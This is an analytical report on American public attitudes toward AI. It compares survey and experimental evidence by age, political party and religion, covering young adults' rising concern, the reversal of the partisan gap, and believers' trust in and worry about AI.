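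Concern jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, rising by 13 points among adults under 30, 14 points among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 points in each of the two older groups. People aged by less than a year in that time, and each bracket contained almost the same birth years, so the increase was a period effect.

After 2024, concern about AI rose only among young adults. The share of 18-to-29-year-olds who were more concerned than excited went from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. If concern depended only on age, it would have stayed level, because the bracket always covers the same ages. Generational replacement is too slow to explain the rise, since only about two of the bracket's 12 birth years were replaced in that time. Even if every newcomer had been more concerned than excited, those who left had held average views, and nobody had changed their mind, the share would have reached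 only about 49%. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds within two years.

So something happened after 2024 that changed young adults' views of AI but not those of their elders. It is unclear whether they reacted this way because of their stage of life or their generation. People in their twenties are finishing their education and looking for first jobs, and any generation might have reacted the same way at that stage. If so, they should worry less as they settle into careers, and the next group of twenty-somethings should become worried in turn. If the cause is their generation, people born between 1997 and 2008 will still be unusually distrustful at 40.

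Polls of "Gen Z" can't yet show whether young Americans distrust AI because they are young or because of the generation they belong to. In Quinnipiac University's poll (2025), the label covered adults born from 1997 to 2007, and the 2026 poll added those born in 2008, who had begun to turn 18. Almost all of them are under 30, so "Gen Z" and "adults under 30" are currently nearly the same people. Pollsters will be able to tell the two explanations apart only once the oldest members of the generation are well into their thirties.

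### Heavy use and distrust

Adults under 30 use chatbots more and know more about them than people over 50, yet they expect the most harm. The figures below come from the February survey that Gottfried and colleagues report.

| US adults, February 2026 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use AI chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Have heard a lot about chatbots | 66% | 52% | 35% | 20% |
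| Expect a negative effect on society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |

The pattern across age groups does not show that using AI makes people distrust it, because it does not hold among individuals within those groups. Adults aged 30 to 49 are about as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots daily, but are 9 percentage points less likely to expect AI to harm society.

The best evidence on individuals is Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 conducted for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. Those who used AI most were the least hostile to it.

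| Feeling AI gives them, ages 14–29 | Daily users | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

The apparent paradox therefore comes largely from treating young people as one group. Many are enthusiasts, but a sizable minority, 19% in this survey, never use AI and mostly dislike it. As with women's use of chatbots, their dislike could be a cause or a result of not using AI.

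Across the whole survey, the share who felt excited about AI fell by 14 points in a year, to 22%, and the share who felt angry rose by 9 points, to 31%. Among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points and hopefulness by 11, though they were no more anxious or angry than the year before. Established users had probably become less positive about AI, rather than reluctant new users lowering the average, because use was flat, with about half of the sample using AI at least weekly in both years.

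Some young people also have little choice about using AI. Gallup found that 56% of school students used it at least weekly, compared with 48% of young adults, and that 52% of students expected to need AI skills for further study. Eight in ten respondents thought it likely that AI tools built to finish tasks faster would make learning harder in the future. A student can rely on a tool to keep up with classmates and still think everyone would learn more without it. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30 said chatbots hurt their creativity, while 25% said chatbots helped it.

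Young people can also be comfortable with AI tools without approving of their consequences. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes a summer 2026 survey by Axios and the research firm Generation Lab of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier. Pew found that concern among adults under 30 rose by 8 points over roughly the same year.

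Unlike using AI, knowing about it is associated with both more concern and more excitement. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited, with 44% at least somewhat excited about AI, compared with 12% of the second. Among Gen Z, 64% said they knew at least a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers, which may help explain why so few young people are undecided about its future.

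### Jobs and catastrophe

Work is the most obvious reason young adults may have changed their minds about AI. Their expectations about jobs changed at the same time as their level of concern. Pew Research Center asked in 2024 and again in June 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years.

| Expect fewer jobs | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
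| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65+ | 58% | 63% | +5 |

In Pew's polling too, young adults started out more optimistic than the middle-aged. Their optimism fell to the same level, but not below it as Gen Z's did in Quinnipiac's poll. Differences in the questions could explain this. Pew asked about the next 20 years and let people answer "not sure," which 14% did. Quinnipiac set no time frame, so young respondents may have been thinking of their next job application.

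In the Generation Lab survey, 3% of young people said an employer had replaced them with AI, and another 24% said this had happened to someone they knew. Talev notes that research has found lower actual losses. Dozens of friends and relatives may know about the same layoff, and applicants who hear nothing back may blame AI without evidence. The survey also found that 78% expected a job search to be somewhat or very difficult. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, suggested that AI is a single, easy thing to blame for wider frustrations.

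Young people who already have jobs are also becoming more wary of AI. Gallup found that 48% of employed Gen Zers thought AI's risks in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37% a year earlier, and only 15% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. But in March 2026, only 30% of all employed Americans told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI making their own job obsolete. Far more people expect a worse job market than expect to be harmed by it themselves, and people who have yet to find a secure job have less reason to feel safe.

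In 2023, YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Yet in Pew's survey that year, the youngest group was the least concerned about AI in daily life, at 42% compared with 61% of the oldest. Since young Americans already worried more about extinction when they worried least about everyday AI, fear of extinction is unlikely to have caused their later turn against AI.

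Even the 2023 result may have little to do with AI. YouGov found that older Americans were less concerned about human extinction from any cause. Its panel is also opt-in, so careless answers from its youngest members may have widened the age gap. The same caution applies to a more hopeful finding from YouGov (2026). In May, 45% of adults under 30 thought it likely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people 45 and older.

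The two worries can also move in opposite directions. In 2025, YouGov found that concern about AI causing human extinction had risen since March, while the share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen. Researchers could ask a probability sample about both jobs and extinction in the same interview, and report the answers by age, to see whether the young adults who fear for their careers also fear extinction.

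## Party: how Democrats came to worry more than Republicans

Like the age gap, the party gap in concern about AI has changed greatly since 2021. Republicans in the United States used to worry more than Democrats, but by September 2026 Democrats were far more likely to call AI's risks very serious. Some surveys from the same period, however, found the parties close together.

Party here means the party a person identifies with or, in many polls, leans toward. Ideology is a person's place on a scale from liberal to conservative. Most Democrats are to the left of most Republicans, but researchers who measured ideology have reached somewhat different conclusions about attitudes toward AI than those who measured party.

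### From Republican concern to Democratic distrust

Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life has the longest record. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans had been more likely than Democrats since 2021 to say they were more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats giving that answer rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025.

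Between 2023 and 2025, a 13-point Republican lead in concern became a 1-point Democratic lead. Most of that shift came from Republicans, whose concern fell 9 points, while Democrats' concern rose 5. Democrats' concern had already risen 15 points by 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so most of its 20-point growth can't have been a reaction to Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025.

By the time Republicans and Democrats had become similarly concerned about AI, they already disagreed about whom to trust to regulate it. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew they trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. A third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

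Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, Biden's last year in office, with answers from February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

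The change of president is the obvious explanation for the shifts in the first row. Democrats' lack of confidence rose by 20 points, while Republicans' fell by only 9, so most Republicans still lack confidence in a government that their own party runs.

The shift in the second row is harder to explain because it concerns companies, which elections don't replace. The national figure was 59% in both years, so the total does not show the change. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them. The newspaper links the change to an administration that promotes AI through deregulation and new infrastructure. Democrats may now see the companies as allies of a president they oppose, though neither poll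 asked them why.

In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is close to the 21-point gap Quinnipiac University found in March in the share who were "very concerned" about AI.

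### Surveys that find little division

Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI as "a relatively nonpartisan issue." In their University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, 85% of Democrats, 87% of independents and 84% of Republicans saw AI as risky for society.

Those shares include everyone who chose "somewhat risky," the middle of five answers, as more than a third of each group did. But the shares choosing one of the top two answers were also nearly equal, at 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans. The survey's date is a more important limit, because Eom and colleagues published their report in June 2026 but ran the survey in October 2025, eleven months before YouGov's poll. They also used an online panel. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, who surveyed 1,330 of its members in 2024, say in *Trust, Experience,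 and Innovation* (2025) that it is not a probability sample.

Eom and colleagues' summary also appears to contain a copying error. It lists 84.2% of Republicans and 74.1% of Democrats as seeing AI as beneficial for society, but the tables give 75.6% and 75.5%, and 84.2% is the Republican figure for risk. However, more Democrats than Republicans supported federal funding for AI research (54% to 45%). Democrats who see AI as risky may still want scientists to study it.

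Another study from the same month had a similar result. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online psychology studies, asked Americans about 16 possible harms from AI and found no statistically significant link between political alignment and overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Travis M.'s technical report for the group dates the data to October 2025.

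The most cited evidence of agreement between the parties in 2026 is weaker than it looks, because the parties differed by 22 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults from the probability panel of NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Overall, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%).

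The same poll asked which party would do a better job of handling AI. The Democratic Party got 23%, the Republican Party 21%, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. The near tie could occur even if all Democrats and Republicans trusted their own party, so it doesn't show that voters agree. The 39% is more informative because it shows that a large share of the public favors neither party on AI.

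The table orders the questions by the size of the party gap.

| Question | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky for society (top two answers) | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov (2026), May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
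| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Annenberg's party groups were small enough that a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. It is harder to explain why two nearly identical questions about speed produced such different gaps. YouGov found a 5-point gap around the start of June, and NORC found a 22-point gap less than four months later. Opinion may have moved over the summer, when data centers became an issue in the midterm campaigns. But the pollsters also recruited respondents differently, YouGov from an opt-in panel and NORC at random, so it is unclear how much of the difference was real change.

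Timing can't explain the whole pattern, though. In February and March 2026, Annenberg found a 7-point party gap in the share expecting AI to affect the country negatively, while Quinnipiac found a 21-point gap in the share who were "very concerned." Democrats and Republicans gave fairly similar forecasts but differed sharply in how strongly they worried.

The party gap is largest when a question names politicians. In the same survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled a list of issues better than Trump. ScienceBlog reports a party gap of 65 points on AI regulation, compared with 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. The answers reflect opinions of Harris and Trump at least as much as opinions of AI. Even so, 24% of respondents said the two would have handled AI regulation about the same, the highest share for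 any issue.

### Conservatism and aversion to AI

Before 2022, researchers had reason to expect conservatives to remain more fearful of AI than liberals. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a psychological theory that conservatism is partly a response to threat and uncertainty. If conservatives are more sensitive to risk in general, they should see more risk in a new technology and be less willing to rely on it.

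In the first of the five studies, 400 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a short introduction to AI that mentioned job losses and the possibility of AI turning against humans. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it was to rely on AI for medical diagnosis and for driverless cars, and how comfortable they would be relying on it. They also rated their own conservatism, and the main analysis used social conservatism rather than party.

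More conservative respondents were less comfortable with both uses. With age, gender, income and education held equal, respondents who were one standard deviation more conservative were 0.19 standard deviations less comfortable with driverless cars and 0.13 less comfortable with diagnosis. These effects are small, and conservatism alone accounted for 4% of the variation in comfort with driverless cars and 1% for diagnosis. Women's comfort was about 10 points lower than men's on the 100-point scale.

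Castelo and Ward argue that conservatives are less comfortable with AI because they see it as riskier. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things passes through a third. For driverless cars, the link between conservatism and comfort all but disappeared once they accounted for how risky people thought the cars were. The result was weaker for AI in general, where conservatives were less comfortable but did not see significantly more risk. People who call driverless cars risky are also very likely to say they are uncomfortable riding in one, so the two ratings may partly measure the same opinion.

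Later studies in the paper left out the warning about AI's dangers and compared tasks with different stakes. The divide between liberals and conservatives appeared only for tasks where failure could do serious harm, not for tasks such as recommending a film.

*Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a series of studies in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept AI's suggestions for movies, music and recipes. This contradicts Castelo and Ward's prediction of no difference for such tasks, but not their finding of aversion to high-stakes uses.

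The larger change is in concern about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals and conservatives also differed on the pace of development in a December 2025 Fox News poll. Although 8 in 10 voters wanted careful development, liberals were among the groups more likely to support a slower pace, and conservatives were among those more likely to favor forging ahead. The question's alternative to caution was rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China," a goal that may appeal more to conservatives than speed for its own sake.

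Even if conservatives are more sensitive to threat, a stable trait can't by itself explain a reversal between 2021 and 2026. Castelo and Ward asked about driverless cars and medical diagnosis a year before ChatGPT was released. By 2026, "AI" also meant chatbots, data centers and an industry that a Republican president was promoting, so people may have had different things in mind when they answered.

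People who see AI as risky also don't always want the government to regulate it. According to a summary of American research by NatCen, the British research organization that runs the British Social Attitudes survey, conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose regulatory oversight. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found a similar pattern among politicians. In 2022 and 2023, when Republican voters were more concerned about AI than Democratic voters, Republican local officials were significantly less supportive than Democratic ones of regulating AI, including through safety rules and audits for bias in hiring.

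### Following leaders or responding to events

One explanation for the reversal is that people follow their party. Few voters have time to study AI policy, so they may adopt the position of politicians they trust and assume the worst about a government run by the other side. Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he says China would gain an advantage, and Democrats who dislike him have an easy reason to distrust a technology he promotes. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI.

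Democratic strategists have also looked for ways to use the issue. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a Blue Rose Research survey on AI and the cost of living. The survey's final slide identifies which messages about AI most increase support for Democrats. ITIF is a technology think tank that disagrees with those messages, so it is not a neutral critic, but the slide is evidence that at least one Democratic pollster was testing AI as a campaign theme by March 2026.

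Party leaders have sent inconsistent signals, though, especially on the Republican side. Tech Brew (2025) describes a populist wing increasingly at odds with the party's Silicon Valley supporters of AI. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone 2026) reports that Republican leaders twice failed to attach such a measure to other bills, and that Trump then issued an executive order. Toscano and Stone wrote it for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes that approach. Republicans who wanted to follow their party on AI could have followed either side. The 54% of Republicans who say AI is developing too fast are closer to the populists than to the president.

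The other explanation is that Democrats and Republicans apply values they already held to new facts about AI. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to be concerned about the effect of technology in general on the environment (75% and 39%), economic inequality (70% and 44%) and discrimination (70% and 44%). Republicans were more concerned about its effect on moral values (75% and 63%). As news about AI came to focus on electricity use and layoffs, it covered more of the topics that already worried Democrats more than Republicans.

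If this explanation is right, the party gap should be widest for harms Democrats have long cared about and narrow for everything else. Annenberg's two 2026 surveys asked about 13 areas of life, and the results mostly fit this pattern.

| Expected impact of AI over 10 years, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: negative | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs: negative | 66% | 50% | 16 |
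| Economy: negative | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Privacy and data security: negative | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Mental health: negative | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| Medical research: positive | 57% | 57% | 0 |

Democrats' worry doesn't seem to be simple hostility to a technology that a Republican president favors, because that would have lowered their expectations for AI in medicine too. The environmental gap in particular seems to come from Democrats' greater concern about the environment in general. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* used a 2025 poll to compare concern about AI with concern about other industries that emit large amounts of greenhouse gases. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, and the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

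Events have also moved both parties in the same direction. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Most respondents took both surveys. Republicans turned against data centers at least as fast as Democrats did, even though a Republican president was promoting them. But a data center is also a local construction project, and people can object to one nearby without worrying about AI.

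Neither values nor party loyalty easily explains every gap. Liberals' worry about human extinction rose by 19 points in three years while conservatives' stayed flat, even though extinction is not a traditional concern of the left. If both groups were responding to news about more capable AI, conservatives' worry should have grown too, unless they heard less of that news or trusted its sources less.

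*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that differences between the parties in AI use reflect people's jobs more than their politics, but that perceived risk of losing a job to AI was an exception. The parties did not differ significantly on this through 2025, but by the first quarter of 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had opened. In the same months, Annenberg found that 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing their job or hours to AI. People rarely change occupation that quickly, so their beliefs must have changed more than their circumstances.

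The leadership explanation best fits the parties' swap in confidence in government, because control of the government changed. Differences in values better explain why the gap between the parties varies from one harm to another. Neither explanation is needed for the rise in Democrats' concern before 2023, since Pew found concern rising among all age groups at that time.

### Experiments with party labels

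Surveys can't separate these explanations cleanly, because Democrats in 2026 had both a president they opposed and new reasons to dislike AI. An experiment could, by describing the same AI bill to everyone but telling some respondents that Democrats had proposed it, telling others that Republicans had, and giving a third group no label. If support followed the label, people would be taking their views from parties, whereas values would be the better explanation if support depended on what the bill did.

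Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, used this kind of design to study trade, another subject on which most people have only general opinions. In two experiments, they randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Researchers could do the same with an AI bill, though party labels may work differently for AI because voters have had decades to learn where the parties stand on trade.

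DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. This warning made the chatbot 28% less persuasive than a neutral message did. A short message can therefore create partisan suspicion of AI, though the chatbot kept most of its influence. The experiment doesn't show whether the warning would also make people see AI as more dangerous.

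Party politics may also discourage people from acting on their worries. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue. They found limited knowledge, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. In a preregistered experiment, they also measured whether respondents signed petitions on Change.org, which is a better test of commitment than a survey answer. They conclude that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. If that holds, a party that adopted AI as its cause could lose some of the people who already agree with it.

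An experiment that ran from August to November 2026 may help separate the effects of identity from those of values. According to its public registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* first asks participants what they expect AI to do, then randomly assigns them to think about different parts of their identity, such as their economic position. Each person then divides $100 among four organizations working on different consequences of AI. If thinking about a different identity changes how people divide the money, the harms they choose to fight depend partly on which group they have in mind.

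## Religion: what believers accept and reject in AI

In surveys from the fall of 2025, most Protestant churchgoers in the United States worried about AI's influence on Christianity, while about a third of practicing Christians considered its spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's.

Researchers measure religion by affiliation (which religion a person belongs to), practice (such as praying or attending services) and religiosity (how religious a person says they are). A finding about one measure may not hold for another, because someone may identify as Catholic but never go to Mass, or pray every day without belonging to a church.

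There is little evidence on how attitudes toward AI vary with religious affiliation, practice or religiosity. US samples include few members of religions other than Christianity, which limits comparisons by affiliation. Most figures on practice come from organizations that specialize in research on churches. Data on religiosity come mainly from academic studies with a few hundred online respondents.

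### Concern and trust among Christians

Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* reports a September 2025 online survey of 1,200 Protestants who attended services at least once a month. In the survey, 61% agreed that they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, and about half of those agreed strongly.

Lifeway also sorted respondents by belief, counting them as holding evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements: that the Bible is their highest authority, that they should encourage others to trust Jesus as their savior, that only his death could remove their sin, and that only those who trust in him are saved. In this group 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of other churchgoers. The overall figure of 61% implies two groups of about the same size, roughly 600 people each, so the 12-point gap is nearly twice its margin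 of error.

Lifeway surveyed only churchgoers, so its results can't show whether religious people worry more about AI than other people do. Among those surveyed, 44% saw nothing wrong with their pastor using AI to help prepare sermons, and 43% disagreed.

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) draws on an online survey of 1,514 US adults in November 2025. Among practicing Christians, 34% agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor, and 60% disagreed. According to Christianity Daily, 29% of non-practicing Christians and 27% of non-Christians agreed.

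The 7-point gap between practicing Christians and non-Christians may be due to chance. The margin of error for the gap would be about 6 points if each group made up a third of the sample, and larger if the groups were smaller. Barna reports a margin of 2 points for the whole survey, but a simple random sample of 1,514 people would have a margin of 2.5, and Barna used quotas rather than random sampling. The statement also compares AI with pastors, so a person who trusts neither can agree with it.

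The table compares practicing Christians with 442 Protestant pastors whom Barna surveyed in December 2025.

| Barna, late 2025 | Practicing Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI misinterpreting scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Worry about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |
| Worry about AI acting as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| Would trust AI with their spiritual growth | 48% | 12% |

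If 83% of practicing Christians fear that AI will misinterpret scripture and 34% rate its advice as highly as a pastor's, at least 17% must hold both views, which is half of that 34%. The groups behind the Lifeway and Barna headline figures, 61% and 34%, need not overlap at all, since the figures add up to less than 100%. The headlines also concern different things, so a churchgoer can be satisfied with a chatbot's answer about forgiveness and still fear what will happen to Christianity if everyone stops asking a pastor.

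In Barna's *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly*, 44% of practicing Christians said they used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. Most of this use was unrelated to faith, though about a third had asked AI for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the past month.

Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports that 66% of practicing Christians said AI was improving their lives, 13 points more than adults overall, but the same share of both groups (57%) called it a threat. When Barna combined the answers into scores for opportunity and risk, 19% of practicing Christians scored high on both, compared with 10% of non-practicing Christians and 7% of people with no faith. Barna's explanation is that deeper faith makes people more aware of AI's promise and its problems.

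Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with most statements a pollster gives them, favorable or unfavorable. Young adults show the same pattern in Barna's data, and Pew found that they give a disproportionate share of the careless yes answers in opt-in samples. Barna's research partner, Gloo, also has a commercial interest in the subject. Acts Social describes it as a technology platform for the faith sector.

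Most Americans reject AI as a spiritual adviser. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 members of its probability panel in June 2025, and 73% wanted AI to have no part in giving religious advice about belief in God, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). In Barna's survey, 30% of all adults rated AI's spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's. Pew asked what AI should do, while Barna asked how good its advice is, and a person might think the advice is sound but still believe a machine shouldn't give it. Pew's 73% also includes nonbelievers, who may oppose religious advice from any source.

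### Why regular worshippers ask AI for moral advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against the assumption that religious people will resist AI in moral matters. Its two preregistered studies, in March and September 2025, surveyed 695 Americans on Prolific. Respondents reported how religious they were, how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they asked an AI chatbot for moral advice, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more).

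People who were more religious asked for moral advice more often. The correlation with religiosity was 0.21 in the first study and 0.27 in the second, and the correlation with religious practice was 0.31 and 0.33. Practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. With age, education, income, social status and political orientation held constant, each additional point on the practice scale went with 0.30 more points on the advice scale in both studies.

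Most of the link between religious practice and asking AI for advice seems to come from a general habit of seeking advice. People who worshipped more often also consulted nonreligious sources more often. Once the researchers accounted for that habit, and for factors such as how much authority people thought chatbots had on moral questions, the link almost disappeared in the first study and fell by about 70% in the second.

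Zheng and colleagues also tested a more theological explanation, that people who see moral truths as objective may not care whether a priest or a machine passes them on. Regular worshippers were more likely to see morality as objective, but after accounting for religious practice, people with that view did not ask AI for advice more often. The link between practice and asking AI was stronger among people with easier access to other advice, so AI does not seem to be a last resort for believers with nobody to talk to.

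These results may not apply to believers in general. Prolific's US respondents are less religious and have had more contact with AI than the Ipsos group the AIMS team used for comparison, so the believers on Prolific may be unusually comfortable with technology. The study also measured religious practice and advice seeking on the same seven-point scale, so respondents who tend to pick high numbers would create a link between the two.

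### Whether AI weakens religion

Religion may shape attitudes toward AI, but AI could also make people less religious. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (*PNAS*, 2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues argue that people turn to religion partly for practical help, for example when they are ill or short of money, and may need it less if machines seem able to solve such problems. They test this idea in five studies.

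| Study | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Number of industrial robots | Religion's importance fell about 3% per decade where robots were common, with no clear change where they were rare |
| 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots | About the same as across countries |
| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in their jobs | Odds of believing in God were 45% lower for each standard deviation of exposure |
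| 238 workers at an Indonesian food manufacturer, over three weeks | Contact with AI at work | Workers with more contact were less religious a week later (correlation −0.24) |
| Experiment with 1,371 people | Reading about advances in AI or in science | Religious conviction was 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale after reading about AI |

The country results control for national wealth, access to electricity and phones, and social values. The New Zealand result holds after adjusting for age, gender, income, political conservatism and how much other science a job involves. The 45% difference is in the odds of believing in God, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as people being 45% less likely to believe. The effect was much smaller when they compared people with themselves over time. Among the 5,542 people who answered at least six waves of the survey, the odds of belief were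 about 2% lower when a person's job involved more programming than usual for them.

None of the large datasets measures contact with today's AI. Industrial robots do tasks such as welding car parts, and a web developer in 2012 could have programmed for years without using AI. Unmeasured factors may also have affected the results of all four observational studies.

The experiment assigned people at random, but it didn't test whether AI weakens faith. Participants rated statements such as "Reading this strengthens my religious conviction," and the comparison group read about topics that included photosynthesis. A believer may feel closer to God after reading about photosynthesis, so lower ratings in the AI group could mean only that a passage about ChatGPT did not have that effect. To show a loss of conviction, the experiment would have needed a third group that read about neither AI nor the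 comparison topics.

If the theory is right, a religious divide over AI could arise without religion changing anyone's opinion. People who like the technology would be more likely to leave religion, so the remaining believers would be warier on average. Jackson and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for another of their findings, that religious people around the world and across the US were less favorable toward automation than nonreligious people, even among those equally favorable toward science. Barna found the reverse, but it asked about AI rather than automation, two years later, when many more people were using AI.

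### Whether thinking about God increases trust in AI

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. Participants who were thinking about God were more willing to consider recommendations from AI and relied less on those from humans, in choices ranging from entertainment and food to mutual funds and dental procedures. Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, which makes human advisers somewhat less appealing. They also found support for the idea in non-experimental data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who could use robo-advisors, programs that give financial advice.

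Experiments reporting that thinking about God makes people more accepting of AI have not replicated well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five that had run online and found no effect distinguishable from zero. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure and gives effect sizes of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. On this scale, which runs from 0 to 1 in strength, an effect size of 0.03 means that thinking about God accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers.

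Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, argue that the effect depends on how well participants follow instructions and what they already think of AI. They may be right, and Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments. But an effect that appears only among attentive participants with particular views of AI could not explain much of a difference between millions of believers and nonbelievers.

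Another finding about reminders of God, that they make people take more risks, also failed to replicate in two preregistered studies with 1,104 people in total (*Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*). So no replicated experiment currently shows that religious thoughts make people more accepting of AI.

### Believers' own arguments

Church statements and interviews give reasons for the concern about AI that polls find among believers. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, to AI. The Vatican presented it, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on May 25, 2026. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the US Catholic bishops' conference (USCCB), reports that Leo called Christianity's most original contribution to the debate its belief that people are always more than their achievements, their data or any technical imitation of them.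 His reason is that people are called to a fullness of life, which they find in relationships and in giving themselves to others.

Leo ties human worth to a calling rather than to achievement, so no advance in AI could refute his argument, not even a system that outperformed people at everything. But the argument has little force for someone who doesn't believe in such a calling and would need another basis for human uniqueness. Belief in a calling also bears on whether an AI system could have rights, and researchers have tested whether religiosity predicts people's views on that question.

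Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that Leo's encyclical also warned of AI eroding human judgment, deepening inequality and making war easier. Secular critics raise the same concerns.

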